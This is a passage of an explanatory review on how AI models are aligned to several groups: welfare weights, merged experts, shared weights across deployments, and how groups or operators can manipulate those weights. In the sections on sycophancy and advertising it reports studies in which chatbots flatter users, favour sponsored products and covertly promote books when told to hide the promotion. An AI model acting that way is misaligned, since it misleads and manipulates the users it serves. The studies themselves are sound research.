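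The researchers tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses and an inspector who could visit only one at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were deliberately put on different scales. The policy that maximised the sum of rewards almost ignored one person. Its Gini index, which is 0 when everybody does equally well, was 0.44, compared with 0.29 for maximin and 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. The experiment shows that maximising a sum can produce very unequal results, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the mismatched scales.

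Calculating these volumes for a language model would be infeasible, but a hospital could apply the idea to its blends. Clinicians prefer a merge to every merge with a higher x, and patients prefer it to every merge with a lower x. At x = 0.5, each group prefers the merge to half of the others, so max-quantile picks the even split regardless of the reward scales. Borda ranks all the blends equally, because the two shares add up to 1 at every x. The max-quantile result depends on counting blends by λ, although equal steps in λ may change the answers by very different amounts. Like any method based on rankings, this approach ignores how strongly each group feels. Patients would get the same share whether the clinicians' blend mildly annoyed them or left them unable to follow the advice.

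### Do welfare weights protect a small group?

Groups that do agree on a scale can use welfare weights to protect a particular group. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study this for a different resource, a limited budget for human feedback, in *Who Should We Listen to More?* An AI model predicts most people's preferences, and the developer can replace some predictions with real answers. The welfare objective is based on how accurately the resulting data represent each person.

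Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave one group arbitrarily badly represented, even when the budget could have met everybody's minimum requirements. They also prove that, whenever all the requirements can be met, some set of positive welfare weights has a best allocation that meets them, though somebody still has to find those weights. The two-expert merge is similar. If clinicians insist on a reward of at least 3.5 and patients on at least 3.6, maximising the equal-weighted sum gives clinicians only 3.36. Welfare weights of about (0.63, 0.37) lead to x = 0.7, with rewards of 3.51 for clinicians and 3.64 for patients, which satisfy both groups.

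The welfare weights matter less as the objective gets closer to maximin. Ding and colleagues show that if one allocation is uniquely best for the worst-represented person, an objective with enough emphasis on the worst-off will select it regardless of the weights. A group that bargains for a higher welfare weight μ may therefore gain nothing if the others insist on an objective close to maximin.

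In their experiments, a randomly chosen tenth of the simulated people had priority, and the budget covered 20% of the comparisons. Doubling this group's welfare weight raised the accuracy of its data by 9 to 10 percentage points, and the group used more than a third of the budget. Accuracy fell for the worst-represented tenth of people, who were mostly outside the priority group. Adding a strong emphasis on poorly represented people restored 1.2 to 1.5 points for them but reduced the priority group's gain.

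The trained models changed much less. On the two datasets where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the welfare objective, changing the setting moved each measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences by at most 0.13 percentage points. Using their method to choose which comparisons to label, instead of choosing at random or by the model's uncertainty, made a difference of at least 0.37 points. The preferences were synthetic, and feedback budgets affect a model less directly than mixing weights do. Still, a group that has won a larger welfare weight should ask what its reward is under the finished model, since the weight alone may have changed very little.

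## What happens when different deployments use different weights?

If a developer leaves the weights until deployment, hundreds of hospitals may each use their own. Each choice can seem reasonable, but together they can leave both patients and clinicians worse off than a single shared choice would.

Suppose two hospitals share the same patients and clinicians. Each hospital picks one of three blends, which give clinicians and patients made-up rewards of (10, 0), (7, 7) or (0, 10). Hospital A gives clinicians a welfare weight of 0.8 and patients 0.2, so it values the blends at 8, 7 and 2 and picks the first. Hospital B reverses the weights and picks the last. Across both hospitals, each group gets a total of 10. With equal weights, both hospitals would value the blends at 5, 7 and 5 and pick the middle one, giving each group a total of 14.

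This result holds only if both hospitals' choices affect both groups and rewards add across hospitals, so that 10 from one hospital and nothing from the other is worth the same as 5 from each.

The weights also have to differ by enough to do harm. Hospital A prefers the middle blend unless its weight on clinicians is above 0.7, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have done no harm. But when hospitals can adjust the blend finely, even a small difference causes some loss. For the earlier pair of experts, the clinicians' reward is 4 − x² and the patients' is 4 − 4(1 − x)². If one hospital sets x to 0.6 and the other to 0.9, the clinicians' total is 6.83 and the patients' is 7.32. If both use 0.75, the totals are 6.88 and 7.50. The loss grows with the square of the gap between the hospitals' values of x.

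Knowing all this may not change what the hospitals do. Suppose each hospital cares about the totals across the whole town but applies its own weights to them.

| Hospital A picks | Hospital B picks | Totals (clinicians, patients) | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (14, 14) | 14 | 14 |
| (10, 0) | (7, 7) | (17, 7) | 15 | 9 |
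| (7, 7) | (0, 10) | (7, 17) | 9 | 15 |

Both hospitals prefer 14 to 10. But whatever the other does, A does better by its own weights if it picks (10, 0), and B does better by its own if it picks (0, 10). This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* discusses such cases, in which several parties value the same results differently and each controls only part of the joint decision. A binding agreement can be better for all of them than any outcome that is stable without one.

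### Why efficient choices share one set of weights

The example follows from a general rule. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an agent that acts for two parties, whose utilities are U₁ and U₂. They prove that if the agent's plan is Pareto-optimal, there are non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, summing to one, for which the plan maximises the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

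The proof assumes that the agent can choose between plans at random. The expected utilities it can achieve then form a shape with no dents, so a straight line can touch any point on the outer edge without cutting through the shape. The slope of that line gives the weights.

For two hospitals, a plan is a pair of blends. If the rewards add up, the weighted sum splits into one part for each hospital:

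w₁(A₁ + B₁) + w₂(A₂ + B₂) = (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) + (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)

To maximise the weighted total across both hospitals, each hospital has to maximise its own part of that total, using the same weights as the other. If their weights differ, both groups can usually gain when the two hospitals change their choices together. Suppose hospital A's choice lowers the patients' score by 7 points and raises the clinicians' by 3, while hospital B's lowers the clinicians' score by 7 and raises the patients' by 3. Reversing both choices leaves each group 4 points better off.

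The rule concerns the welfare weights μ, not the mixing weights λ. Two hospitals with different patients may need different values of λ to give the groups the same μ. The rule also doesn't determine which welfare weights the hospitals should share. If both gave clinicians a weight of 0.8, the totals would be (20, 0), which is Pareto-optimal but leaves patients with nothing. Patients would be better off with (10, 10), even though it is wasteful, so they have good reason to resist a common standard until they know which weights it would set.

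Hospitals that share weights can also behave differently. If the middle blend gave each group only 4, the best even-handed plan would be for one hospital to pick (10, 0) and the other (0, 10), because totals of (10, 10) beat (8, 8). Equal weights allow this because both extremes score 5. Merging is meant to prevent such poor compromises, but it is less reliable when the groups' rewards conflict strongly.

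In that case the hospitals would need some way to decide who takes which side. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem using groups of nine AI agents that share limited capacity. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when the researchers gave all nine agents the same number, and 7.25 when each agent got a different number. Nine of the groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, while none of the groups with a common number did.

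### When separate choices are better

Now suppose each output affects only the person who asked for it. A clinician picks (10, 0), a patient picks (0, 10), and each gets 10. If the developer had imposed the middle blend, each would have got 7. The zeros no longer matter, because nobody in the other group reads the answer. This is consistent with the common-weights rule, because if only patients use a deployment, every positive weight on patients leads to the same choice.

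Most uses fall in between. Suppose each group gets the full reward from its own assistant's blend, plus a fraction s of the reward it would get from the other group's blend. If the groups choose separately, each gets 10, because the other group's blend is worth nothing to it. If both use the middle blend, each gets 7 + 7s, which is better once s exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If the middle blend were worth 9 to each group instead of 7, s would only have to exceed 1/9, or about 11%. So the case for common weights depends on both how far effects spread and how much each group gives up by compromising.

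Writing style is usually near the private end. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers could let users choose any tone and style, and they think a rude or sarcastic assistant might be acceptable, but a racist one would not. They also point out that a company takes a commercial risk if its staff use a rude assistant to write to customers, because the customers have to read the messages.

Personal advice can also affect people who never see it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees too readily, made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, which also hurts the other person involved. Conlon and Schwardmann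 (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that the conflict experiment compared a flattering chatbot with one designed to do the opposite, so it doesn't show how people would have behaved without AI.

*Medical triage* is near the other end. A fully booked clinic can see an urgent patient today only by rescheduling someone else. If one desk gives more weight to urgent patients and another to people who booked early, whether a patient keeps an appointment may depend on which desk answers the phone. The argument for common weights is therefore strong here.

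*Hiring* also affects other people, since an employer who fills a job with one applicant turns the rest away. But the rewards don't simply add up, because a second job offer is worth much less than the first. Suppose two employers' screening tools have the same three options as the hospitals, and each group of applicants cares only about its better result. Separate weights then give each group 10, while the compromise gives each group 7. If every employer used the same weights, the same people might be rejected everywhere. Efficiency alone doesn't require uniform weights, though there may be other reasons to restrict employers' choices, such as discrimination law.

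Political information is the hardest to classify, because readers may be happiest with an answer that fits their own outlook, but their votes affect everyone.

### What do separate agents show about separate weights?

People increasingly also have their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when such agents share something scarce. It compared a single coordinator that served everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In the main version, the agents could message each other. The tests covered 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, with up to five models in each setting. The settings were researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for a software release, patients phoning a fully booked clinic, and groups placing a joint order or booking.

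The table shows the results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows give the share of the best possible value. The clinic figures show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
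| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the joint orders, one user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of the trouble had simpler causes, so these results don't prove that separate weights do harm. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With the joint orders, agents often checked out before seeing a message containing the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message each other.

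Agents can also fall short when they have the same goal. In the software release, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to get the most valuable set of changes in before the deadline. The agents still merged the more valuable of two changes first only 19–49% of the time, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator.

The experiments came closest to imposing common weights when the agents were told the release manager's order of priority. In the hardest release scenario, this raised the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 97%, well above the coordinator's 79%. The coordinator was not given this ranking, so the comparison favors the team. The Sonnet 5 team's score rose only from 55% to 67%, and in one of the easier scenarios the Opus 5 team's score stayed at 91%. These tests used about five runs per scenario.

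Shared priorities can therefore be a good deal of help to separate agents, though not reliably. The experiments compared a shared order with no order, and never gave agents conflicting weights on the same groups. Both groups lost in the two-hospital example, but a low score for the budget or the release doesn't mean that every user lost, because those scores measure total value.

### Does personalisation push people apart?

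Kirk and colleagues argue that personalisation causes a harm that individual users have little reason to consider. A model that learns from someone's reactions will tend to reflect their existing views, so they meet fewer opposing views, become more confident, and trust information from their own side too readily. If this happens to enough people, society loses some of its common ground and misinformation spreads more easily. Kirk and colleagues call this a negative externality, meaning a harm that falls on people who had no part in the choice. They also warn that if developers set no limits, people could end up using models with very different political values.

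In the earlier example, each user gets 10 from their own blend and 7 from the shared compromise. If the division caused by separate blends takes more than 3 away from each user, they would all be better off with the compromise, yet each would still gain by switching back to their own blend.

The argument drew mainly on research into social media and search engines, because in 2023 the main public chatbots did not yet offer personalised models. Kirk and colleagues also give the opposing argument that a single standard may impose one culture's outlook on everybody. They would allow models to express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values.

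Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reports that six chatbots handled political questions very differently, some with a clearer partisan slant than others. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, looked at differences within one product. Just before the US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same questions from their own accounts, with its memory of their past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The findings are preliminary and do not cover the answers' effect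 on voters.

Experiments on people give less support to the fear of polarisation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 participants to make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then talked to a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the reverse. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened the effect, but still didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

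Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot passed on useful information despite its flattery. But their participants all used the same underlying model, and most of the tasks were not partisan. If two groups used models trained to express different views, they might not receive the same information.

On political topics the results are mixed. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), and warn that a preference for agreeable chatbots may entrench beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann read that work as showing that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations with language models to deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth. About 44% of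 participants said talking to the model had changed their views on US political issues. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the conversations did.

The instructions given to a model can affect how polarised its users are. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which one version of GPT-4o encouraged people towards the political centre and another reinforced their initial views. People who used the centrist version were less polarised afterwards than those who used the other, and some of the difference remained a month later. This comparison can't show whether the centrist version drew people together or the reinforcing version drove them apart.

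Chatbots may also affect public debate differently from how they affect the person using them. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) concludes that language models push political positions apart but soften feelings between the sides. It suggests that people who draft posts with a language model tend to get text that affirms the position already under discussion. None of this research varied the weights on group experts, and the slant that CITP measured was small. Kirk and colleagues' concern is still reasonable for models built with different political values, but the evidence doesn't justify treating every personal setting as a threat to social cohesion.

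### Can groups agree to weights that change?

The common-weights rule assumes the groups agree about the facts. But patients and clinicians may also disagree about what an answer will do, for example whether blunt warnings make people more likely to take their medicine. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that groups with different beliefs can both expect to do better if their weights shift as the evidence comes in. Critch wants to make sharing a system more attractive, because parties that can't agree may buy separate machines that compete.

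Critch and Russell illustrate the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If a robot splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, although neither cares about the colour, and no fixed pair of weights can produce it.

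The robot should multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot later observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. The robot also uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. If the two share beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the rule reduces to the ordinary fixed-weight sum.

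In the stroke example, suppose clinicians think there is an 80% chance that blunt letters will reduce missed doses, and patients think the chance is 40%. If the two groups start with equal weights, the clinicians' weight would rise to 0.67 if missed doses fell and drop to 0.25 if they didn't. If two hospitals saw different results and didn't share them, the same agreement would give them different weights. An auditor who found the difference couldn't assume that either hospital had broken the agreement.

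The groups have good reasons to hesitate before signing. Alice and Bob can't both be right, and someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet, less than the 20 from sharing. The result also assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind, so patients and clinicians should probably compare their evidence before they bet. Correctly predicting the effect of a letter also seems a poor reason to give a group's interests more weight.

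The loser also has a reason to back out. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing under the agreement but would get 20 from an equal split. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to honour them after the bets are settled. A hospital that still has both experts could reverse the shift just by entering the old λ.

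## How can the weights be manipulated?

Anyone who wants to tilt the stroke assistant towards patients or clinicians can change λ directly, if they have access to it. They can also tamper with the inputs to the rule that the groups agreed on for setting λ, such as the groups' reported preferences, their sizes or the test prompts. A public log of λ would reveal a direct change. Tampering with the inputs is harder to spot, because the hospital still follows the agreed procedure but gets the wrong value of λ.

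### Changing λ itself

Someone who already holds the experts needs little skill to manipulate the weights. One expert may be there to protect people, for example by discouraging patients from changing their own drug doses. An operator who thinks its warnings hurt business can set its weight to zero, and the software will treat this as an ordinary setting, like the zero weights that Shi and colleagues tested. A developer that lets operators download the experts would do better to train the protection into the base model and every expert, so that no choice of λ leaves it out.

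Operators may have a financial reason to skew the weights. Nobody seems to have documented a company doing this with the weights on group experts, but companies have set other weights with profit in mind. From 2017, Facebook's ranking software counted an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported this from internal documents and linked it to Facebook's wish to keep people engaged. Posts that drew such reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait, according to Nieman Lab (2021), and misinformation fell after Facebook cut the weight on "angry" to zero.

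Advertising gives AI companies a similar motive. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested how language models behave when the company's interests conflict with the user's, and most of the models put the company first in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options in 94%. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test closer to the stroke assistant, with 12 models and 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. Both tests were experiments, so they show what models will do under commercial pressure, not what any hospital has done.

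People respond to this kind of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a search page or with a chatbot's help, and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. In some versions, they told the chatbot to promote those books and never reveal that it was promoting them. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), there were two experiments with 2,012 participants, who chose sponsored books substantially more often when the chatbot actively persuaded them than when a search page listed those books first. Participants could also keep the book or take a dollar instead, and those choices showed no significant loss from being persuaded.

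Users have some defence against a biased instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all of them. The request did not work when the sponsored product was harmful, and it would probably do less against a bias in the model's parameters. A patient would also have to suspect bias before making such a request. Doctors who recommend a drug trial should tell the patient if they have a financial interest in it, but as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out, a chatbot has no such duty to its users.

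An operator that has to maximise an agreed welfare objective can't pick λ directly, but it may still pick the test prompts. Suppose clinicians score two blends equally. Patients give blend A 8 on routine questions and 2 on frightening ones, and give blend B 6 and 5. If half the prompts are frightening, B wins by an average of 5.5 to 5. If only a fifth are, A wins by 6.8 to 5.8. A hospital that preferred A could therefore get it by testing on more routine questions, while still publishing accurate scores.

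### Lying about preferences and sizes

The groups can also tamper with the inputs. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that fine-tunes one model for several departments of a company, or for several hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider multiplies each group's reward by its reported size, which acts as the group's welfare weight. It then adds up the results, subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, and picks the model with the highest total.

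The obvious way for a group to manipulate the weights is to overstate its size. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the provider charges nothing, groups can usually also gain by lying about their preferences. Their proofs assume that rewards are already on a common scale, so a group can't multiply all its scores by ten.

One theorem shows that a group that likes some answers more than others, but gives none a score of zero, can always do better by lying, whatever the other groups report. It can lower the score of its least favourite answer, and the provider's model will then produce that answer less often. Another theorem covers groups whose lowest score is already zero. For a wide range of penalties, such a group still gains by lying if a small change in one of the reported scores would alter how well the final model serves it. Sun and colleagues argue that this condition is very likely to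 hold. Only a group that likes every answer equally is sure to have no reason to lie.

They then tested two lies in games built on Llama-2 7B, an open language model. In the first game, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, which was about summaries, one group cared about faithfulness and the other about overall quality. The provider in each game picked from a set of rewarded soups, so a false report could change λ without anyone changing it directly.

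One of the lies was to multiply the group's size by a number α. The other was to report

β × (own reward) + (1 − β) × (other group's reward)

which is the truth at β = 1. With a larger β, the group pretends to dislike whatever the other group likes. The three draft answers about a second stroke show how this works. On the true rewards, the equal-weighted sum narrowly picks the blunt answer over the gentle one, by 1.25 to 1.20. If patients lie with β = 1.5, they report 1.5 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.075 for the blunt answer and still report 0.60 for the gentle one. The totals become 0.975 and 1.20, and the gentle answer wins.

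Both lies benefited the group that told them in both games, whether the groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. Sun and colleagues also simulated games with three groups, which valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. In the game below, the groups' true sizes were 4, 5 and 3, and the helpfulness group lied about its size. The payment column shows what it would owe under a scheme the researchers propose as a remedy.

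| Size reported | Value to the group | Payment | Value minus payment | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without payments, the group would more than triple what it gets by doubling its reported size, and the groups' total value would fall by about a third. Reporting 6 achieves nothing, because the provider has only a few merged models and the lie is too small to change which one it picks. Choosing from a few merged models therefore deters small lies but can make big ones very rewarding.

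The groups in these games were reward models with invented sizes, so the results can't show how often real departments or patients would lie. A group can inflate its size without knowing anything about the others, but lying about its preferences requires some idea of what the other group wants. A hospital that published every group's score for every blend would give groups that information, though the same figures would also help an auditor.

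### Charging groups for their influence

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to charge each group for the loss it causes the others. The provider works out which model it would have picked if the group had not taken part. The payment is the others' total value under that model, minus their total value under the model the provider actually picks. This is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard tool in auction theory. The full rule also counts the penalty for moving away from the original model, which the example below leaves out.

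Suppose the provider can choose among three merged models.

| Model | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Total | Total if group 1 doubles its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

If both groups report honestly, the provider picks the second model. Without group 1, it would have picked the third, which is worth 8 to group 2. Group 2 gets only 6 from the second model, so group 1 pays the difference of 2 and is left with 4. If group 1 doubles its reported size, the provider picks the first model. Group 1 then gets 9, but group 2 gets only 2, so group 1's payment rises to 6 and it is left with 3, which is less than the 4 it gets by reporting honestly.

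Sun and colleagues prove that with these payments no group can gain by misreporting its size or preferences, and that an honest group never ends up with a net loss. If the provider measures the rewards with an error of at most ε, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. For a large class of training rules, any other payments that keep groups honest can differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report, which leaves little room to lower them. The method requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, which rules out maximin and the Nash rule.

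Merging makes the payments easier to calculate. A provider that trains from scratch needs one extra training run per group to find the model it would have picked without that group. With merged models, it only has to search the same set of blends again.

Collecting the money is harder. A company that sells fine-tuning to hospitals already invoices them, and a hospital could perhaps charge its departments. But the calculation subtracts money from rewards, so somebody has to decide how much money a point of reward is worth. A group with no budget also can't pay, however much it cares. If the hospital paid on behalf of both patients and clinicians, neither group would have a reason not to exaggerate how much it cares.

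The provider must also be careful about where the money goes. If it passes group 1's payment on to group 2 as compensation, group 2 could gain by claiming that the third model is worth 10 to it instead of 8. The second model would still win, by 12 to 11, but group 1 would pay 4 instead of 2, and group 2 would receive the extra 2. If the provider keeps the money, it earns more when the groups disagree more, which is an odd incentive for the organisation that trains their experts.

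Payments can also go to the people who give feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform adjusts each worker's weight after every round, aiming to give honest workers more influence or pay in the long run. That could suit workers who are judging what users want. But if patients and clinicians honestly want different things, giving more weight to whichever group seems more accurate would unintentionally decide the dispute in that group's favor.

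### Inflating a reward

A group can gain influence at an unchanged λ if it controls the scale of its reward. This is easiest to show for the method that combines the experts' predictions. Developers usually train an expert to maximise its reward while penalising it for moving away from the base model. In theory, the ideal expert for group i gives answer y the probability

πᵢ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(rᵢ(y) / β)

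where π_ref is the base model's probability, rᵢ is the group's reward and β is the strength of the penalty (a different β from the one in the games). Mixing the logarithms of the experts' probabilities in proportion to λ means raising each probability to the power λᵢ and multiplying them together. Since the weights sum to one, the result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(Σ λᵢrᵢ(y) / β)

This is exactly the model that training on the reward Σ λᵢrᵢ would ideally produce. Shi and colleagues base their method on this result, and *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula. The formula holds for whole answers, but software that works token by token only approximates it.

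In the formula, λᵢ and rᵢ appear only as a product. Doubling a group's reward therefore has the same effect as doubling its λ while leaving everyone else's alone. Suppose there are two possible answers, which the base model finds equally likely, and β is 1. Clinicians give the blunt answer 1 and the gentle one 0, and patients do the opposite. With λ at one half each, both answers have a weighted reward of 0.5, so the mixture picks each half the time. If clinicians double their scores, the blunt answer's weighted reward rises to 1, and its probability becomes

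1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 62%

Clinicians would have needed a λ of 0.75 to achieve the same thing openly. The published weights would still be 0.5 and 0.5.

Merging averages the models' parameters instead, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. But training on a doubled reward is equivalent to halving β, so the expert ends up further from the base model and probably pulls the average further in its direction.

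Clinicians could manipulate the weights without access to the reward model. If they honestly prefer the blunt answer 73% of the time, they could agree to pick it 88% of the time, which would double the reward gap the developer infers.

If the groups search for the λ that maximises an agreed objective, the best lie depends on the objective. In the two-expert example, patients gain by doubling their scores if the objective is the sum, but under maximin they lose by doubling them and gain by understating them. If they report every score one point too low, the two groups' apparent rewards are equal only at x = 1, so a maximin search gives the patients' expert all the weight instead of two-thirds. Patients' true reward rises from 3.56 to 4, and clinicians' falls from 3.56 to 3. The same lie has no effect under the sum, and under the Nash rule it moves x only from 0.78 to 0.82.

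Developers can limit crude inflation by scaling all the rewards to the same range. Sun and colleagues' theorems show that this isn't enough, because a group can still change the order or spacing of its scores within that range.

### Raters who answer strategically

Group reports come from individual raters, who may have their own reasons to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses raters who know that their answers will shape the model. It shows that two recent training methods for people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting.

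One of their examples fits the stroke assistant. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.5 for both bluntness and warmth, while a cold one scores 0.75 for bluntness and 0 for warmth. A clinician cares only about bluntness and a patient only about warmth. The balanced answer has a total reward of 1 and the cold one 0.75, so a system that maximises the sum picks the balanced answer. If the clinician pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes bluntness, her reported reward for the balanced answer drops from 0.5 to 0. That answer's total drops to 0.5, so the system picks the cold answer instead. The clinician's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the patient's falls from 0.5 to 0.

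The same pretence can work under maximin. If the patient values bluntness and warmth equally, an honest clinician gets the balanced answer, which gives each of them 0.5. If the clinician claims that the balanced answer gives her nothing, she appears worst off and again gets the cold answer.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all the benefit to everyone else, however many honest raters there are. She does this by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to accompany the answer she slightly prefers. This case is contrived, and real features would rarely coincide this way.

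Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method must sometimes achieve only 1/k of the best possible total reward. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that, when there are at least three options, a fully strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or ignore all but two of the options. Suppose ten raters have different favourites but all like the same second choice almost as much. A rule that follows one rater gives that rater a reward of 1 and may give the others almost nothing, while the shared second choice would give a total of nearly 10.

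Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for making lying nearly useless. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, takes each feature's median across raters, and allows for errors in the estimates. Suppose five raters' weights on warmth are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If the last rater claims 9 instead of 0.9, the average jumps from 0.32 to 1.94, but the median stays at 0.3. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as each rater judges more examples. Voting rules that ignore how strongly people feel can offer similar protection.

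The guarantee holds only if the system can adjust each feature independently, such as adding warmth without reducing bluntness. Blends of two experts don't allow this, because moving λ changes every feature together. The median also needs a reasonable number of participants. The usual median of two numbers is their average, which either party can shift as far as it likes. So the method could protect the patients' expert from one dishonest patient, but could do little about a dispute between patients and clinicians as groups.

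### Does fixing λ first keep groups honest?

If groups lie to change λ, one defence is to fix λ before they report anything. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for a random dictatorship. For each request, the system picks one participant at random, with probabilities given by λ, and answers as that person would want. Nobody can gain by lying, because a lie can't change how often they are picked and can only make the answer worse for them when they are.

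Fixing the weights doesn't prevent manipulation when experts are merged. In the two-expert example, the clinicians' ideal model is at x = 0 and the patients' is at x = 1. With λ fixed at one half each, the merge lands at 0.5, where the patients' reward is 3 and the clinicians' is 3.75. If patients exaggerate their preferences until their expert sits at x = 2, the merge lands at 1, the patients' ideal. Their reward rises to 4, and the clinicians' falls to 3. Clinicians could respond by pushing their own expert to −1, which would bring the merge back to 0.5, but the two experts would then be further apart and probably harder to merge well.

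Under a random dictatorship, exaggerating would hurt the patients, because half the requests would go to a model at x = 2, which gives them a reward of 0 instead of 4.

Groups lose the compromise in exchange for this honesty. When two hospitals chose among blends worth (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10) to clinicians and patients, the middle blend gave each group 7. Tossing a coin between the two extremes gives each group only 5 on average, and a patient who asks a single question may get the clinicians' favourite answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost total, such as when a few people care intensely about something that most others weakly oppose. The loss was limited in their four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Assuming that a fixed list of features captures what people want, they also show that a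 single model can reproduce the lottery's average results.

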